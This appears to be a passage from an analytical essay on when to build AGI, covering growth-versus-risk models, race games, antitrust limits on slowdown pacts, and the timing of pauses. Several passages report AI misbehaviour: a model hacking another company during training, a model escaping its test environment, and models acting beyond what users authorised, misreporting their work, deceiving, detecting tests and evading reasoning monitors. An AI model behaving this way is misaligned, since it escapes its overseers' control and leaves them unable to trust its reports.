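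A good record with one system may also be weak evidence about the next. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes the danger of running a model of a given ability from the danger of advancing to a stronger one. Another year of using today's models gives evidence about the first danger but hardly any about the second, which matters most when deciding whether to build superintelligence.

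Gans's argument is stronger for milder harms. Disinformation, cheating and lost jobs depend on how people respond to AI, so researchers can't learn much about them without letting people use it. Society can still respond if these harms occur, but it can't always undo the adoption of AI. Acemoglu and Lensman doubt that schools could remove chatbots even if it became clear that they harmed learning, and this is a reason to try them in a few schools first.

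### What incidents in 2026 have taught

OpenAI discovered that one of its models was dangerous before releasing it to the public. The model hacked another AI company while still in training, and OpenAI stopped the training in response. Everyone survived this bad signal, but the model was not contained during training. Had it been capable of much worse, discovering this before release would not have helped.

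Without waiting for a public release, METR also estimated how fast Anthropic was progressing, which bears directly on how soon AI might improve itself beyond human control. But outsiders learned less than METR did because they could not see the redacted evidence. Koh and Sanguanmoo worry about this kind of gap.

In both cases, people learned by building and running advanced systems, rather than by waiting or from public use. A ban on public release would still allow this, while a ban on training would limit researchers to existing systems. Those systems now misbehave enough to give researchers plenty to study for some time, but studying them can't show whether a much stronger one would be deadly.

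## Waiting until society is richer

Ordinary growth will make people richer even without AGI, so society could wait until it is wealthy to launch AGI. Richer people have less reason to risk their lives for further growth, and they will pay more to reduce that risk.

### Richer people gamble less

Under Jones's g/δ rule, AI that people can switch off is worth starting only while v(c), the value of a year of life, is below the growth rate divided by the annual risk. With 10% growth and a 1% annual risk, that threshold is 10, and v(c) is 6 today.

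Suppose society waits while consumption grows by 2% a year and the risk stays at 1%. With γ = 2, v(c) reaches 10 when consumption is 11/7 of today's level, which takes log(11/7) ÷ 0.02 ≈ 23 years. After that, AI is no longer worth launching, and it never will be again because incomes keep rising. Jones doesn't make this calculation, but it follows from his formulas.

| γ | Highest annual risk worth starting, today | In 20 years | In 50 years | Years until a 1% risk is too high |
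|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7% | 1.6% | 1.4% | 200 |
| 2 | 1.7% | 1.1% | 0.6% | 23 |
| 3 | 1.7% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 12 |

For launching AI to remain equally attractive as society grows richer, AI would have to become safer as fast as v(c) rises. At present that means cutting the annual risk by 0.3% a year if γ = 1, 2.3% if γ = 2 and 4.3% if γ = 3. These rates are easy to meet if safety research is going well. If it isn't, the case for launching weakens as society grows richer.

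The calculation leaves out longer lives, which matter a great deal. In Jones's model of a one-time risk with γ = 2, the risk worth taking for 10% growth falls from 4.9% today to 3.1% after 23 years of ordinary growth, and to 1.8% after 50. But if AI also halves mortality, the acceptable risk falls only from 29% to 26.5% in 50 years, and it never drops below 25%. Waiting until society is richer therefore means never building an AI that would only raise incomes, but it doesn't rule out one that would also cure diseases.

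The static model also leaves out the people who would die during the wait, about one in six over 23 years at today's death rate. If the value of life rises only in proportion to income, as most of the OECD's estimates suggest, v(c) stays near 6 and waiting to get richer does not change how much risk people would accept.

### Safety as a luxury

The static model does not include spending to make AI safer, although richer people usually want to buy more safety. Robert Hall and Charles Jones used this idea in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (2007) to explain why Americans devote a growing share of their income to health.

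In *Life and Growth* (2016), Jones extended the argument to new technology. Inventors can work on things people enjoy or on things that keep people alive. As incomes rise, a planner moves inventors towards life-saving work, even if growth slows. If inventions can kill, the planner may eventually stop the dangerous ones altogether.

There is some evidence of such a shift. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) points to the rising share of American research and spending that goes to health, and to a sharp rise since 1970 in the cost of complying with health, safety and environmental rules. The evidence is only correlational, and most of it concerns dangers that people can see around them. We have not yet seen a society spend on that scale to protect itself from extinction.

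Leopold Aschenbrenner applied the idea to extinction in a 2020 draft. In his model, the yearly risk of catastrophe rises with the production of consumer goods and falls with the production of safety:

yearly risk = constant × C^ε ÷ H^β

Here C is total consumption, H is the total output of safety goods, and ε (epsilon) and β set how strongly C and H, respectively, affect the risk. (This β is not the discount factor in Gans's model.) A poor society puts nearly everything into C, so the risk climbs, but as the society grows richer it moves workers and scientists into H until the risk falls. If ε is much larger than β, however, consumption adds danger faster than safety work can remove it, and catastrophe is inevitable at any level of wealth.

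### The existential risk Kuznets curve

Pollution often rises as a country industrialises, then falls once people can afford to clean it up. Economists call this an environmental Kuznets curve. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, work out when the risk of extinction would follow the same path. Their function is

yearly risk = constant × A^α × x^β

where A is the level of technology, measured by the most that society could consume, and x is the share of this that it actually consumes. If x is 0.9, people give up a tenth of their possible consumption for safety, either by paying for protection or by banning something profitable but dangerous.

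In the paper's illustration, α is 1 and β is 2, so doubling technology doubles the risk, while halving x cuts it to a quarter. A society that doubled its technology and halved x would therefore consume the same amount at half the risk. Society can reduce risk this way whenever β is larger than α. Otherwise, catastrophe is unavoidable unless consumption falls to zero.

While technology is primitive, the best policy is to consume everything (x = 1) and let the risk grow. Later, the future is worth more and extra consumption is worth less, so the planner starts cutting x. The simulation starts in 1949, when nuclear war between superpowers became possible, and assumes γ = 1.5, 2% growth and a risk of 0.1% a year today. In this simulation, the risk peaks around 2049, and the chance of surviving forever from today is about 65%.

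After its peak, the risk declines very slowly. Under the paper's formulas, technology eventually grows by 2% a year but consumption by only 0.8%, because people spend so much on safety. Even so, the risk falls by just 0.4% a year, so it takes about 170 years to halve. Wealth alone may therefore take a very long time to make AGI safe.

If the curvature parameter γ is 1 or less, people value extra consumption too much ever to give up enough of it for safety, and catastrophe is eventually certain. If γ is above 1, the risk falls fast enough for humanity to have some chance of surviving indefinitely.

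In the model, making society permanently richer affects its safety policy in roughly the same way as making it more patient, meaning lowering its discount rate. Expecting future wealth, including wealth from AGI, also gives society a reason to spend on safety now, because a more valuable future is worth more protection.

### Why standing still can be dangerous

If yearly risk depends on the level of technology, total risk is the yearly risk at each level multiplied by the years spent at that level, summed over all levels. Faster progress reduces the time spent at every level.

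Suppose humanity must pass through three stages of 20 years each before it reaches safety, with a yearly risk of catastrophe of 0.1% in the first, 0.5% in the second and 0.1% in the third. The total risk is about 13%. If humanity moves through the stages twice as fast, the total falls to about 7%, even though the most dangerous stage begins sooner. If it instead stops forever in the first stage, the 0.1% risk continues every year, and catastrophe eventually becomes almost certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner compare this with sending the world back to 1924. The yearly risk might be much lower than today's, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and enough repetitions would presumably end in catastrophe.

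But "eventually" can be a long time away. In the three-stage example, stagnation is safer for the first 140 years. A ten-year pause in the first stage, followed by the same progress through the stages, adds less than one percentage point to the total risk. People would offset this added risk if they used the pause to lower the peak risk from 0.5% to 0.45% a year. This is therefore a strong argument against permanent stagnation but a weak one against a pause in which safety improves even slightly.

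A reader in the forum discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* raised a related worry: if existential risk will climb to a very high peak before it falls, and humanity is still near the start of the climb, it may do better to stay there than to hurry through the peak. AGI could well bring such a peak. In the discussion of Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, another reader started from Toby Ord's estimate of about 19% for the existential risk from human activity over the next century. After excluding AI and unforeseen technologies and lowering the risk from engineered pandemics, the reader got between 0.3% and 4%. On those numbers, most of the risk comes from technologies that people have yet to build.

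### Technology in general, not AI in particular

The result concerns technology as a whole, because Trammell and Aschenbrenner speed up everything that affects the risk by the same proportion, including both vaccines and viruses. They accept that speeding up some technologies and holding back others may be safer, and they say they are not arguing against regulating dangerous uses. A pause on AGI would leave most of the economy growing at its usual rate, so it would be very different from the stagnation they warn about.

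They also give an example in which faster technology is fatal. Suppose safety tools improve at a rate that doesn't depend on how fast other technology advances. Humanity may survive if technology advances slowly enough for the tools to keep up, but catastrophe is certain if it advances so fast that they never catch up. Alignment research may be partly like this, because some of it takes years of thought that a richer economy cannot speed up.

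AI may also be dangerous mainly when it is first introduced, as in Jones's one-time model. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this transition risk, as opposed to state risk, which comes from living with a technology. When the only danger is in the transition, stopping completely is always safest. If doubling the pace exactly doubles the yearly risk, speeding up has no effect on the total risk, because the transition takes half as long. If the yearly risk more than doubles, speeding up increases the total risk.

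Good policy can change this. With β = 2 and γ = 2, a short burst of faster progress still lowers the total risk if doubling the pace, with safety effort held fixed, would multiply the yearly risk by less than eight. But this generous limit assumes that one safety measure protects against many experiments at once. Monitoring wastewater for new viruses works this way, but safety equipment doesn't because every laboratory needs its own.

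In the latest version of the paper, from December 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) keep both kinds of risk and conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk "is typically positive and may easily be high". They add, in a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), that this rate can be finite when faster experimentation is disproportionately dangerous, but stays above zero as long as existing technology carries any risk. Neither statement gives a safe date for AGI. If AGI arrives within a few years, it will come long before the slow decline in the simulation makes much difference. Growiec and Prettner add that if AI's aims become fixed before people recognise the danger, the extra spending on safety may never happen.

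### Whether wealth would buy safety

A rich society still has to act on its preference for safety, and Carl Shulman, who studies existential risk, has criticised the 2020 model for assuming coordination. A single planner gets the whole benefit of any safety measure it pays for. But the United States has only about 4% of the world's people, so a government that counted only Americans would ignore about 96% of the lives that a safer AI would protect. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley consider present policy far from optimal, even for a government that discounts the future in the usual way. If they are right, lack of money isn't what holds governments back, so getting richer might do little for safety. It could even add to the danger by giving careless governments and companies more resources to build AI.

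Harris (2023), in *Summary*, sets out three objections to the Kuznets curve from the philosopher David Thorstad. First, risk in the 2020 model comes from consumption, but the most worrying dangers seem to come from technology. The threat of bioterrorism, for instance, grows with the ability to make viruses, however much people consume. Second, putting more people to work on safety may not reduce the risk. Third, governments may not adopt the best policy even if the model describes it correctly.

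A commentary on the draft, *existential risk and growth deep dive 3*, replies to the first objection. It argues that ideas in a research paper do no damage until someone builds something, so a civilisation could know how to make advanced AI and remain safe by never making it. This is a fair point about a civilisation with one government, but it is less reassuring when knowledge spreads and a single builder could endanger everyone.

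The 2024 version addresses the objection more directly because its model has risk rising with technology itself, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this makes the model robust to Thorstad's criticism. But they still assume that people can always reduce the risk by giving up enough consumption. Nobody knows whether that is true of superintelligence. If society could never afford enough work to control superintelligence, wealth would help only by making people more willing to go without it.

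### The dangers of ordinary growth

While society waits to get richer, the science that creates wealth will also advance, and some of that science is dangerous. Clancy, a research fellow at the funder Open Philanthropy, compares the benefits of faster science with the danger that it will let more people engineer deadly viruses. Clancy's report covers biology but not the risk of AI taking control, partly because companies rather than universities drive progress in AI.

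Clancy's preferred estimate is that an average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. These benefits outweigh the harm from new biological dangers if those dangers kill less than about 0.15% of people a year and cannot end civilisation. The available forecasts of these deaths are well below that level.

Extinction makes the answer much less clear. Clancy uses forecasts from a tournament in which 170 superforecasters and subject experts still disagreed after debating one another, sometimes for dozens of hours. The superforecasters' median chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity by 2100 was 4%, and the experts' was about 10%. Clancy calculates that the experts' yearly risk of extinction was about 140 times the superforecasters'. In one version of the model, someone who trusts the experts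 and thinks the long-run future is worth more than 100 years of today's welfare should not want science to go faster. Someone who trusts the superforecasters would have to value the future enormously to reach the same conclusion.

Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, although their poor record on AI progress gives some reason for doubt.

The order in which technologies arrive also matters. Clancy worries that faster progress in biology could give terrorists new weapons before AI provides a defence. A long pause on AI alone might have the same effect, because biology would keep advancing. But AI can also teach people to make such weapons, so the pause would delay some attackers as well as some defences.

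### Spending money instead of time

A society could spend more on safety now instead of waiting until it is richer. Jones estimates how much in his 2025 paper on reducing AI's existential risk. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP when facing a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. He accepts that nobody has shown 4% to be the right amount. Still, if a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per person ($85,000).

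In the model, AGI is coming anyway and brings a one-time risk of extinction in ten years. Society chooses what share of GDP to spend on safety until then. The main assumptions are:

- The risk is 1% if nobody spends anything.
- Spending can remove at most half of it.
- Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part.
- γ is 2, people discount later years at about 1%, and future generations count for nothing.

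The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade. Jones also ran 10 million simulations, varying the risk from 0 to 2%, the share of it that could be removed from 0 to 100%, and the value of a life, the effectiveness of spending and the time available over wide ranges. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, mostly where the risk was small and spending achieved little. In a later draft, Jones writes slightly more cautiously that spending at least 1% "can be justified" in most cases.

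These percentages are too high for the assumptions behind them. In the main case, a year's GDP removes a quarter of a 1% risk, or 0.25 percentage points. At $10 million a life, that is worth $25,000 a person, but it costs $85,000. The mistake seems to be one of units. The model measures spending as a share of ten years' GDP but enters the value of a life in single years' consumption, which makes each life count for ten times too much. Putting both in the same units gives quite different results:

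| Risk if nobody spends anything | Best share of GDP, Jones | Best share of GDP, matching units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3% | 0 |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0 |
| 1%, counting as many future people as are alive today | 29.5% | 5% |
| 5% | – | 8.3% |
| 10% | – | 15.8% |

With this correction, some spending is worthwhile in only about one in seven of the main simulations, and in about half of those where Jones lets the risk go as high as 10%. His conclusion therefore fails for selfish people who put the risk at 1%, but holds for people who accept AI researchers' median estimates of 5% or 10%, or who care even moderately about later generations.

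How much spending reduces the risk of extinction is a guess, and the first dollars may reduce it far more than Jones assumes. Spending 1% of GDP for ten years costs about $8,500 a person. That is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by at least about 0.085 percentage points, which is a twelfth of a 1% risk or a sixtieth of a 5% risk.

Actual spending is much smaller. One percent of American GDP is about $290 billion a year. Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risks of every kind in 2020. That figure is old, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider it a great underestimate because it leaves out the cost of regulation and work aimed mainly at smaller disasters. Even if the true amount were 100 times Ord's estimate, it would be about a thirtieth of $290 billion.

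More money could shorten a pause considerably. In Bostrom's model with today's death rate, people facing a 50% launch risk that falls by 10% a year should wait about 20 years and launch at a risk of 6%. If extra spending doubled that rate of decline to 20%, they should wait about 13 years and launch at a risk of 3%. The shorter wait and lower risk would be worth a great deal to them.

Doubling the budget for safety research may not double its rate of progress. Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that building an unsafe AGI is easier to divide among many teams than building a safe one. If he is right, a richer world would speed up the dangerous work more than the safety work. A pause would then have to provide some of the years that safety research needs, however much money was spent on it.

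## What rivalry between firms and states does to the date

Every date worked out so far assumes a single planner who can wait as long as waiting helps. Real developers have rivals, and one that waits five years for a safer AGI may find that someone else launched a dangerous one after two. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic, which in February 2026 dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, explained that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals carried on.

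### A race between two states

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose whether to race to superintelligence or to pause. A state that "pauses" can still win, but it moves more slowly because it takes every precaution. Its AI is safe if it wins, whereas a win by a racing state carries a 15% chance of a catastrophe that ruins both states.

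When two equally capable states make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one races, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−0.15/σ))

where 0.15 is the safety it gives up and σ (sigma) sets how much luck affects the result. At σ = 0.1, the racing state wins 82% of the time.

The earlier examples put extinction at 0, life today at 6 and life after a successful launch at 8. Suppose that losing to a rival whose AI is safe is worth only 4, because the winner would dominate the loser. A state that races against a careful rival can then expect

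0.82 × 0.85 × 8 + 0.18 × 4 ≈ 6.3

The other results follow in the same way. State A's expected well-being comes first in each pair:

| Losing is worth 4 | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 6.0, 6.0 | 4.2, 6.3 |
| A races | 6.3, 4.2 | 5.1, 5.1 |

If B is careful, A gets 6.3 by racing and 6.0 by being careful. If B races, A gets 5.1 by racing and 4.2 by being careful. So A races whatever it expects B to do, and B does the same. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both end up with 5.1 when they could have had 6.0 if both had been careful.

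But perhaps the loser would be no worse off than today, so that losing is worth 6:

| Losing is worth 6 | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 7.0, 7.0 | 5.6, 6.7 |
| A races | 6.7, 5.6 | 6.0, 6.0 |

Now A wants to be careful if B is careful and to race only if B races. Both states prefer to stop racing, but each needs to believe the other will stop too. With these numbers, A should be careful if it thinks there is at least a 48% chance that B will be.

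One game changes into the other when losing is worth about 4.9. If losing is worth more than about 7.2, each state is careful even if its rival races. For losing to be worth that much, the winner would have to share about 60% of the gain from AGI with the loser.

The danger of racing matters just as much. If losing is worth 6 and the racer's advantage stays at 82%, both states race when racing carries a risk below about 10%. Between 10% and 30%, each is careful only if it trusts the other to be, and above 30% each is careful whatever the other does. Roussel and colleagues picked 15% as a compromise between a survey with a median of about 5% for extinction and an older one with 31% for "bad or extremely bad" outcomes. With the other values fixed, that choice determines which of these three situations the states are in. Two governments may also disagree about the risk, and one that puts it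 at 5% will race even if its rival puts it at 20% and holds back.

The model overstates the case for caution in one respect, because it assumes that a careful launch is perfectly safe. In the second table, both states would go back to racing if a careful launch carried a risk above about 6% and racing kept the same advantages.

### When one state is ahead

A state that is far behind can be harder to keep from racing than the leader. Suppose the leader would win 90% of the time if both were careful, and losing gives a state a well-being of 6. If only the other state races, its chance of winning rises from 10% to 33%, and its expected well-being from 6.20 to 6.27. The leader should still stay careful, because racing would lower its expected well-being from 7.0 to 6.6. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion".

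The state that is behind gains so little by racing that a promise raising the value of losing from 6 to 6.3 would be just enough to stop it, provided the state believed it.

States also have more reason to be careful when luck plays a larger part in who wins. At σ = 0.2, a racing state beats an equally capable careful one only 68% of the time, and in the second table both states are careful without needing to trust each other. σ measures how unpredictable the winner is, because one of the two states always wins in the formula. Roussel and colleagues instead describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all.

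They admit that the scope for a moratorium looks limited now, but think it is growing because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. Their evidence is mostly open letters, American polls, safety summits and new government institutes from 2023 to 2025. It shows that more people are worried, but gives little indication of how leaders in Washington or Beijing weigh a catastrophe against losing the race. President Trump has claimed that whoever wins superintelligence wins, which suggests he puts a very low value on coming second.

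### When firms race for a prize they would rather nobody won

Companies face a similar problem, and there are more of them. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide their computing power, staff and money between speed and safety. Putting more into speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while putting more into safety delays its AGI but makes it less likely to end in doom. When the same total resources are split among more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom.

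Above a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for the winner, because a firm that drops out can do even worse. With the same numbers as before, a launch at a 30% risk of extinction is worth 5.6 on average, less than the 6 of a world without AGI. But if a rival wins with an equally dangerous system and the firm gains nothing from it, the firm can expect only 0.7 × 6 = 4.2. It would prefer that nobody built AGI, but it wants to be first if someone is going to. Wioletta Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that firms "may as well participate", since a catastrophe would hit them anyway.

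This could explain why some AI executives warn of extinction while spending billions on the technology that might cause it, and why they ask for rules that would bind their rivals too.

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but its effect on the risk per launch depends on how many firms there are. Extra resources make the eventual AGI safer if the number of firms is below the critical number, because firms can increase safety as well as speed, and more dangerous if it is above. A limit on computing power would therefore always delay AGI, but if there are few firms it would also make the launch riskier. Nobody knows whether today's handful of leading laboratories is above or below the critical number, so a government can't use the model to decide whether a limit on chips would be worthwhile.

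Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, binding commitments to go slowly and a cautious public AGI project can each help in some circumstances. A commitment works because rivals slow down when a competitor does. But they have to believe the commitment, and Anthropic's abandoned promise may make them doubt the next one.

### How much earlier a rival makes a launch

Qi's model gives some idea of how far competition can move the date. Two firms each develop a system that gets better and safer with time, but by less each year. Whichever releases first gets a larger share of the market. A firm that waits for the best moment risks its rival releasing just before it, so each is willing to release slightly earlier than the other. The release date moves earlier until releasing first is worth no more than releasing second with a better system.

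Suppose the gap between a system's quality and the best possible quality closes at a continuous rate of 20% a year, and firms discount profits at 5%. A firm with no rivals would release after about eight years. With a rival, the first release comes much sooner:

| Market share of the first firm | First release |
|---|---|
| 55% | 3.8 years |
| 60% | 2.6 years |
| 75% | 1.0 years |

Even a small advantage for the first firm halves the time spent on development, though the exact figures depend on the assumed rates. In the model, more work always makes a system safer, but more work on AGI might also make it more capable and more dangerous.

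Qi also concludes that a compulsory wait between finishing a system and releasing it would backfire, because firms would finish earlier to keep the same release date. That doesn't follow from the model's formulas. The wait reduces the profits of the first and second firm by the same proportion, so neither has a new reason to hurry. They would finish at the same time as they would without the wait and release the same system later.

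Tan asks in *The Suicide Region* why the United States and China are investing faster in AGI even though both acknowledge that it might cause a global catastrophe and uncertainty normally favours waiting. In Tan's model, as in Qi's, each player fears that a rival will move first, so a country that waits may lose its chance to launch first.

### Who dies if the winner fails, and who can check

Roussel and colleagues find that fear of catastrophe can stop a race, while Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that firms may race in spite of it. Both assume that the loser shares the catastrophe. Their findings differ partly because of the number of players. One of two states can remove a good part of the danger by holding back, whereas one of ten similar firms would give up its chance of winning for a small reduction in risk, because the other nine would still be racing. Roussel and colleagues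 also expect a moratorium to be harder to sustain with more players.

A state has less reason to hold back alone when a rival's failed launch would kill its people too. If a failed launch killed only the people of the state that launched, and everyone else carried on at 6, B's recklessness would no longer kill A's people. In the second table, A would then need only a 9% chance that B was careful to justify holding back, down from 48%. When the catastrophe is shared, a state's own care gives it little protection, but it has a strong reason to pay its rival to stop or to agree to inspections it would otherwise find intolerable.

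How much inspections can achieve depends on the game. In the second table, reliable evidence that B is careful is enough to make A careful. In the first, A would race even if it were certain that B had stopped, so inspections help only if B can respond when it finds A racing. Suppose B promises to be careful until it catches A racing, and then to race too. A can expect 6.0 if it keeps the agreement, 6.3 if it cheats undetected, and 5.1 if it cheats and B finds out early enough to catch up. A therefore does better by keeping the agreement if the chance of being caught in time is above about 24%, which is well short of perfect verification. The difficulty is the timing, since a state that discovers a secret project a month before launch has too little time to catch up.

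Amodei wants outside evaluators to do this checking among companies, with the same access as an employee, as some bank supervisors do. He calls this the key step for verifying any promise about pace. Anthropic has committed to it without waiting for its rivals. These evaluators could tell one laboratory that another was keeping its word, but the laboratories would still need permission to make the agreement.

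### The antitrust problem

American antitrust law lets a company slow down alone but may forbid it from agreeing with its competitors to slow down together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise among rivals to improve their products more slowly looks a lot like such an agreement. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warned that fear of the law could also deter clearly useful cooperation, such as joint safety tests.

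In his September essay calling for slower development, Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman welcomed the idea of common federal safety requirements but said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or new legislation. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

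On 18 September four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They allege that the companies agreed to slow down, which would make the subscriptions less valuable, and they want triple damages and a court order against the agreement. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that their complaint rests almost entirely on public statements. The plaintiffs cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as evidence of intent.

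Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for rules or an exemption. They argue that competition makes each company accountable for safety. In a prisoner's dilemma, competition weakens that accountability, because a company that takes more care loses to one that takes less. But the plaintiffs have a point about private agreements, because companies that control the pace together could choose one that suits their profits, and nothing would oblige them to spend the extra time on safety.

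The companies have found little sympathy in Washington. Some senators tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*), but Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that want both more regulation and an exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration later called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep out competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). That article describes the exemption the companies wanted as broad, whereas Amodei had asked for a narrow one.

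Antitrust specialists mostly oppose an exemption too, but many think the companies can do a lot without one. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published in November, most of the experts who responded rejected a formal exemption, and many wanted guidance from regulators. The Justice Department could, for example, say in a "business review letter" whether it would challenge a particular plan. One expert said industries have long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, antitrust lawyer Evan Miller also identifies several existing routes to joint safety work.

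One of the Chamber's experts doubted that courts could weigh safety against lost competition at all, citing the Supreme Court's 1978 decision against the National Society of Professional Engineers. The engineers had agreed not to compete on price and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the Court refused to accept public safety as a defence for suppressing competition. This precedent is a problem for AI companies because an agreement to slow down is meant to suppress competition over speed. Companies could much more easily defend sharing test results or methods for detecting deception, but each would still have the same reason to launch first.

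A law imposing the same speed limit on every American developer would avoid the problem, because the companies would be obeying a rule instead of making an agreement. But it would not bind developers in China, so the American government would still face the choice in the tables above.

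## When a pause helps most and how it can backfire

A company, government or group of states with the power to stop AI development can use that power now or save it until AGI is nearly finished.

### Stopping early or stopping late

The case for an early pause is that society may otherwise miss its chance:

1. Nobody knows how much computing power it takes to train a dangerous AI, as Scher and colleagues point out, so developers could pass the dangerous level without noticing.
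2. Better algorithms let developers build the same AI with fewer chips each year, so inspectors have to find ever smaller sites.
3. A society that waits may therefore stop too late, or find that it no longer can.

If the computation needed for a training run keeps falling to a third each year, as it has historically, a run that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 40 in five years and 14 in six. The MIRI draft agreement would let anyone keep 16 chips without monitoring.

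The case for a late pause is that society can probably pause only once:

1. Researchers learn more about making AGI safe from a nearly finished system than from today's models (Bostrom's "safety windfall").
2. The public will accept only so much delay, and a pause that seems pointless makes people less willing to accept another.
3. Society should therefore save its pause for the time when each month achieves most.

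There is little evidence for the claim about public patience. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also warns that if calls for a pause go unheeded and no catastrophe follows, people will stop listening to those who made them. The open letter of 2023 was more or less ignored and no catastrophe followed, yet support for slowing down has grown since. But because the letter never led to a pause, the public didn't have to give anything up. People might well lose patience with a real pause that put them out of work.

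The two cases are easier to compare with numbers. Suppose that:

- AGI is four years away, and developers launch it as soon as they have it.
- The launch risk is 50% today.
- Safety research lowers the risk by 5% a year for the next two years, and by 20% a year in the last two, when researchers have nearly finished systems to study.

Without a pause, the risk at launch is 0.5 × 0.95² × 0.8² ≈ 29%. A four-year pause that starts now lowers it to 24%, if nothing but safety research advances in the meantime. A one-year pause immediately before launch lowers it to 23%, and a four-year pause at that point lowers it to 12%.

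A late pause is therefore much better if someone can be relied on to stop in time. If missing the moment to stop means only that AGI launches at the 29% risk, planning for a late pause is still better than stopping now unless the chance of missing it is above 69%. But if it means that an AI has already escaped and will kill everyone, a 13% chance of missing it is enough to favour stopping now. The choice depends more on whether a developer that goes slightly too far can still turn back than on how fast safety research goes.

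### OpenAI's delays in 2026

OpenAI paused its most advanced training in August 2026 and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI said it also paused because of early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might have reached the company's "critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI still released that model, GPT-6 Astra, to the public on 3 September, 16 days after announcing the pause.

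On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model was less lazy than its predecessor but did not stay reliably within what users had authorised and did not report its work accurately enough. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was also more deceptive than its predecessor.

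OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later, on 17 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reviewed the company's safety report. On most alignment tests the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. Because these comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra, they don't show how much OpenAI improved on the shelved model, but they do suggest that seven weeks did not fix inaccurate reporting.

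SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, got a clearer result in less than three weeks. It received the model on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version with its outer filters switched off rarely refused requests for help evading biological screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied a new version that refused every such request. The versions with full safeguards had always refused, so the public was probably never exposed to the fault. Even so, a few weeks with the finished system were enough to find and fix a weakness that earlier Astra models did not have.

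Late testing thus works well on faults that testers can see. It works less well on models that behave differently when they recognise a test, a problem that is worse in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor. A developer that plans to stop late must rely on its tests to decide when to stop, so this trend is a reason to stop earlier.

### A leader, a government or a treaty

How long a pause can last depends largely on who imposes it. Bostrom compares three forms:

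| Who pauses | How long it can last | What usually ends it |
|---|---|---|
| The leading developer | As long as its lead, now a few months | A rival catches up |
| One government | Until it changes the law, though foreign rivals may catch up sooner | Foreign competition or a political decision |
| Many governments by treaty | Decades, if they enforce it everywhere | Agreement that AI is safe enough, or the treaty's collapse |

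A leading developer can use its lead to work on safety without any new law or inspectors, and the pause is very unlikely to become permanent because rivals will catch up. If the leader's evidence of danger is strong enough, the next company may agree to stop too. But the pause is short, and Bostrom thinks it is unclear who is ahead now. In the example above, a six-month pause just before launch would lower the risk from 29% to 26%. OpenAI paused training in this way, and the company says doing so put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

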